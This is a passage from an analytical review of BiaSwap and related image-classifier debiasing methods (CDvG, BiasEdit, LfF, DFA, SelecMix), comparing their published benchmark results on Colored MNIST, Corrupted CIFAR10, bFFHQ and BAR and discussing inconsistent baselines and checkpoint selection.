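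Jung and colleagues' own method, CDvG, uses the bias of an image translator. They train StarGAN, a network that converts pictures from one class to another, with the ordinary class labels. StarGAN contains a classifier that checks whether a converted picture looks like its target class. On biased data, this classifier learns the bias, so the generator can pass this check by changing the gender of a face instead of its age. When the target is "old", a picture of a young woman may gain thick eyebrows and a beard. CDvG keeps the label "young" for the new picture and trains the final classifier to give the original and converted versions similar internal features.

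The converted faces look unnatural to people, but such pictures can still help in training. On Corrupted CIFAR10 with no bias-contrary images, the converted pictures alone raised accuracy from 16.04% to 24.25%, and adding the requirement for similar features raised it to 28.44%. CDvG still depends on the bias being easier to learn than the class, since otherwise StarGAN would change the wrong attribute.

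*BiasEdit* first identifies the bias in words. A model that processes both images and text lists keywords for every training picture. Among the keywords that make a class more likely, BiasEdit selects the one that most reduces the uncertainty about whether a picture belongs to that class. On bFFHQ, this gives "woman" for the young class and "man" for the old one, even when the training set has no exceptions to this pattern. An existing image editor then follows a written instruction to turn a young woman into a young man and leave the rest of the picture unchanged.

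It also changes the class itself, for example by turning a young woman into an old woman and relabelling the picture. Neither step requires training a generator, but both rely on large pretrained models. The bias must also be possible to describe in words.

One experiment supports BiaSwap's choice to start from existing photographs. On bFFHQ with no exceptions, ordinary training averaged 68.64% accuracy across bias-guiding and bias-contrary faces. Adding edited photographs raised the average to 80.70%, while adding pictures generated from written captions lowered it to 62.02%. The generated pictures often lost details such as pose and camera angle. Training on a mix of original and edited photographs no larger than the original set still reached 80.33%, so the gain did not come simply from having more images.

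*BiasEdit* cites BiaSwap among earlier generative methods and says the images from such methods are often unrealistic and still biased. But its comparison of eight methods doesn't include BiaSwap, so the paper doesn't show how much better its edited faces are than BiaSwap's swapped ones.

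## Benchmark results and their later use

Kim and colleagues tested BiaSwap on two datasets to which they had added a bias artificially and on two collections of real photographs.

### The datasets and the two tests

The artificially biased datasets are Colored MNIST, where the bias is colour, and Corrupted CIFAR10, where it is the type of image corruption. Each has four versions, in which 95%, 98%, 99% or 99.5% of the training images are bias-guiding. The remaining Colored MNIST training images have random colours.

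Nam and colleagues built BAR (Biased Action Recognition) from existing image collections and Google image searches. Paid workers answered yes-or-no questions about each picture, such as whether a picture of someone fishing showed the water's surface. The 1,941 pictures that showed an action in its typical place became the training set, and the other 654 became the test set.

Kim and colleagues took the faces in bFFHQ from Flickr-Faces-HQ, a set of 70,000 photographs. "Young" means aged 10 to 29 and "old" means aged 40 to 59. According to *Supplementary material for BiaSwap*, the training set has 19,200 images and the test set has 2,000, and age and gender are unrelated in the test set.

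Kim and colleagues evaluated each classifier on two tests. The bias-guiding test uses new images that follow the training pattern, while the unbiased test uses images whose biasing attribute is random. For bFFHQ and BAR, they removed the images that follow the pattern from the unbiased test and called the rest the bias-contrary test.

BAR doesn't include a bias-guiding test set, and BiaSwap doesn't explain where the one it used came from. All four scores on that set are multiples of 1/180, so it probably had 180 images.

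### What the original results support

The table gives accuracy in percent on the unbiased test for the first two datasets and on the bias-contrary test for bFFHQ and BAR.

| Dataset | Bias-guiding training images | Vanilla | ReBias | LfF | BiaSwap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 95% | 79.54 | 96.28 | 84.72 | 90.85 |
| Colored MNIST | 98% | 62.62 | 90.16 | 75.88 | 85.29 |
| Colored MNIST | 99% | 48.76 | 84.19 | 70.05 | 83.74 |
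| Colored MNIST | 99.5% | 32.67 | 62.82 | 61.61 | 85.76 |
| Corrupted CIFAR10 | 95% | 35.68 | 45.49 | 42.32 | 41.62 |
| Corrupted CIFAR10 | 98% | 29.68 | 31.52 | 35.23 | 35.25 |
| Corrupted CIFAR10 | 99% | 24.51 | 25.04 | 29.27 | 32.54 |
| Corrupted CIFAR10 | 99.5% | 23.12 | 20.49 | 27.10 | 29.11 |
| bFFHQ | 99% | 51.03 | 53.66 | 55.61 | 58.87 |
| BAR | 100% | 49.59 | 39.29 | 52.13 | 52.4 |

BiaSwap's biggest lead is on the most biased version of Colored MNIST, where it beats both ReBias and LfF by more than 20 points. ReBias is ahead on the three less biased versions, but the comparison is uneven because ReBias targets texture and colour, and it used a convolutional network on the digits while the other methods used a fully connected one.

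Oddly, BiaSwap scored two points higher with 0.5% exceptions than with 1%. A few green zeros may be enough for the generator to learn green, so having more of them would matter little. The difference could also be chance, since Kim and colleagues give no standard deviations.

On Corrupted CIFAR10, BiaSwap is slightly less accurate than LfF when 95% of the training images are bias-guiding (they follow the bias), ties with it at 98%, and leads by two to three points at the higher levels. Most of that lead comes from bias-guiding test images. At 99.5%, BiaSwap correctly classifies 96.82% of the images in the bias-guiding test. Such images make up a tenth of the unbiased test, so they contribute about 9.7 points of BiaSwap's 29.11% accuracy there. The other 19.4 points come from the remaining nine tenths, so BiaSwap is right on about 21.6% of the images that break the pattern, compared with 21.1%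 for LfF by the same calculation.

At 99%, the corresponding figures are 25.4% and 24.2%. LfF does better on the exceptions in the two milder versions, by about two points at 98% and four at 95%.

BiaSwap beats LfF by 3.3 points on bFFHQ, or about 33 faces out of roughly 1,000. Later papers list standard deviations of 0.8 to 3.2 points for LfF on this kind of test, so chance could account for some of the gap. On BAR, BiaSwap's lead of 0.3 points amounts to about two photographs if the paper used the standard test set.

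BiaSwap's clearest advantage over LfF is on bias-guiding images, where its accuracy was between 93.33% and 99.13% on every dataset, while LfF's ranged from 59.85% to 91.67%. The gap was widest on faces, where BiaSwap scored 99.13%. A vanilla classifier scored almost as high on bias-guiding faces, so this result alone does not show debiasing. But BiaSwap also beat the vanilla classifier by almost eight points on bias-contrary faces.

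The size of the gap may depend on when training stopped. *BiasEdit* reports experiments on a version of bFFHQ with no exceptions. LfF's accuracy on bias-guiding faces was 97.88% when the researchers chose the checkpoint (a saved state of the network) using validation images with the same bias as the training set, and 67.88% when they chose the one that did best on bias-contrary faces. Kim and colleagues don't explain how they chose their checkpoint.

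BiaSwap scored higher than Stylised ImageNet, which repaints photographs in the style of paintings, on Colored MNIST with 99% bias-guiding images (83.74% against 40.79%), BAR (52.44% against 50.51%) and the full unbiased bFFHQ test (78.98% against 69.86%). Kim and colleagues suggest that Stylised ImageNet scored lower because its pictures are unrealistic and it ignores the biasing attribute. BiaSwap differs from it in both respects, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

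### The same baseline in different papers

LfF's accuracy on Corrupted CIFAR10 varies greatly between papers, partly because each uses one of two versions of the dataset. Nam and colleagues and Kim and colleagues used the same ten types of corruption. The version Lee and colleagues made for DFA keeps six of them but replaces snow, fog, spatter and JPEG compression with two kinds of noise and two kinds of blur.

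| Who ran LfF | Types of damage | 95% bias-guiding | 99.5% bias-guiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nam and colleagues | Original ten | 59.95 | 31.66 |
| Lee and colleagues | Original ten | 58.99 | 33.95 |
| Kim and colleagues | Original ten | 42.32 | 27.10 |
| Lee and colleagues | DFA's ten | 50.27 | 28.57 |
| Hwang and colleagues | DFA's ten | 50.95 | 29.36 |
| Jung and colleagues | Probably DFA's ten | 48.49 | 25.58 |

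Kim and colleagues and the other two groups all used the original ten types of damage, so that choice can't explain why LfF did so much worse for Kim and colleagues. They replaced LfF's usual network, ResNet-20, with ResNet-18 so that all methods would use the same one. This change is probably not the whole reason, since Lee and colleagues also used ResNet-18 for their photographs. Another possible cause is that Nam's and Lee's teams randomly cropped and mirrored the training images, a step that Kim and colleagues don't mention.

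BiaSwap's own scores on Corrupted CIFAR10 are lower than the ones these two teams obtained for LfF at every level of bias, by more than 17 points at 95%. This doesn't prove that LfF is better, because BiaSwap might also have improved under their training conditions. But a lead of two or three points in the original table is weak evidence for ranking the methods.

The baselines on BAR differ even more. Nam and colleagues measured 51.85% for ordinary training, 59.74% for ReBias and 62.98% for LfF. In the BiaSwap paper, ReBias scores ten points below ordinary training instead of eight points above it, and LfF scores almost 11 points lower than Nam and colleagues measured. Nam and colleagues started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, while Kim and colleagues mention no such pretraining.

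LfF's score on faces also rose in later work. With 1% exceptions, it got 55.61% of bias-contrary faces right in the BiaSwap paper and 69.24% in Choo's group's later study of biased helpers. The later score is ten points above BiaSwap's published score. Part of the increase may come from checkpoint selection, since *BiasEdit* lists the later study among the papers that chose checkpoints using the bias-contrary test images.

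BiaSwap's large lead on Colored MNIST holds up much better. With 99.5% bias-guiding images, LfF scored 63.39% in Nam and colleagues' own test and between 52.50% and 66.54% in the three later papers. BiaSwap's 85.76% is at least 19 points above all of these scores.

### Later methods and the missing code

Jung and colleagues found no official code for BiaSwap, so they copied its eight published scores for Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR10 into their table to compare it with CDvG. They left its bFFHQ entry blank. The published 58.87% would not have been comparable because their version of bFFHQ had 0.5% exceptions instead of 1%.

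The next table adds DFA and SelecMix, with each method's scores from its own paper. The SelecMix column shows results without LfF. The bFFHQ row gives accuracy on bias-contrary faces.

| Dataset | Bias-guiding training images | BiaSwap | DFA | SelecMix | CDvG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 95% | 90.85 | 89.66 | 91.56 | 96.73 |
| Colored MNIST | 98% | 85.29 | 84.79 | 87.03 | 96.90 |
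| Colored MNIST | 99% | 83.74 | 81.73 | 83.55 | 96.13 |
| Colored MNIST | 99.5% | 85.76 | 65.22 | 70.47 | 95.73 |
| Corrupted CIFAR10 | 95% | 41.62 | 51.13 | 54.00 | 42.75 |
| Corrupted CIFAR10 | 98% | 35.25 | 41.78 | 47.70 | 35.16 |
| Corrupted CIFAR10 | 99% | 32.54 | 36.49 | 41.87 | 33.25 |
| Corrupted CIFAR10 | 99.5% | 29.11 | 29.95 | 38.14 | 31.50 |
| bFFHQ | 99.5% | – | 63.87 | 71.60 | 56.80 |

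On Colored MNIST, BiaSwap scores about the same as DFA and SelecMix until the exceptions become very rare, when it scores 15 to 20 points higher. CDvG outperforms all three at every proportion of exceptions tested. With no exceptions, it scores 96.16%, compared with 12.53% for ordinary training.

The Corrupted CIFAR10 rows are less reliable because the dataset has two versions. Jung and colleagues list the original ten types of damage, but they refer readers to DFA's repository for the data. Their ReBias scores also match those in the DFA paper to two decimal places. Their table therefore probably compares BiaSwap's scores on one version with other methods' scores on the other, and the small differences between BiaSwap and CDvG mean little.

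Combining CDvG with LfF's weights helped much more than either method alone, raising accuracy from 42.75% to 52.31% in the 95% version. This suggests that making new images and giving more weight to the rare real ones can complement each other. Kim and colleagues did not try combining BiaSwap with LfF's weights.

Jung and colleagues also write that BiaSwap fails when a dataset has no exceptions to its bias, but they did not test this. BiaSwap scored about three points higher than ordinary training on BAR, the closest test case.

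Like *BiasEdit*, the papers on DFA, SelecMix and Diffusing DeBias leave BiaSwap out of their comparisons.

### What became of the face dataset

The dataset made for BiaSwap stayed in use longer in these papers than the method did. Most of the papers use the version that Lee and colleagues distributed with DFA, which also has 19,200 training images but only 96 bias-contrary ones, half as many as in the BiaSwap paper. Its test set has 1,000 images, half of them bias-contrary.

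Later papers credit different sources for bFFHQ. Jung and colleagues and *BiasEdit* credit the BiaSwap paper, while Hwang and colleagues cite the DFA paper when they introduce the dataset. Ciranni and colleagues credit BiaSwap with the "original" version but describe the one with 0.5% exceptions. A score on "bFFHQ" can therefore refer to either version, and one version gives a method twice as many exceptions to learn from as the other.

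Lee and colleagues also dropped the bias-guiding half of the test, reasoning that a biased classifier gets those faces right anyway, which inflates its average. Scores on the bias-contrary half rose from 63.87% for DFA in 2021 to 71.60% for SelecMix in 2022 and 74.67% for one version of Diffusing DeBias in 2025. The gain from 2022 to 2025 is uncertain because, with 500 test faces, sampling error alone is about two points.

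Other teams got lower figures when they reran DFA, 61.60% in the SelecMix paper and 54.33% in the CDvG paper. Jung and colleagues report two results for CDvG on bFFHQ without exceptions, 48.80% in their main table and 42.80% in an appendix that uses the last training epoch.

*BiasEdit* argues against judging methods on bias-contrary images alone and against using those test images to choose the checkpoint. It compares nine methods trained on bFFHQ without any bias-contrary images, using two ways of choosing checkpoints. The table shows five of the methods, including DeNetDM, which is based on differences in network depth.

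| Method | Biased validation set: bias-contrary | Biased validation set: bias-guiding | Bias-contrary test set: bias-contrary | Bias-contrary test set: bias-guiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 37.96 | 99.32 | 44.04 | 97.04 |
| LfF | 39.52 | 97.88 | 46.80 | 67.88 |
| SelecMix | 39.20 | 92.20 | 57.48 | 62.68 |
| DeNetDM | 49.13 | 99.07 | 62.80 | 98.26 |
| BiasEdit | 62.46 | 98.93 | 71.33 | 97.33 |

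Choosing the checkpoint using the test images raises SelecMix's accuracy on bias-contrary faces by 18 points but lowers its accuracy on the other faces by almost 30. A paper that reported only the bias-contrary score would hide this loss. Kim and colleagues made a similar argument against LfF in 2021.

Jung and colleagues acknowledge that recent methods, including their own, concentrate on extreme bias, and they leave datasets with mostly bias-free images to future work. *BiasEdit* describes its four benchmarks as small, controlled stand-ins for larger collections of images from the web.

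Removing all the exceptions creates another problem, because the labels then fit gender as well as they fit age. BiasEdit avoids this by using the class names, "young" and "old", in its editing instructions. LfF and SelecMix use only the images and class labels, so part of BiasEdit's lead over them comes from the extra information in the class names.
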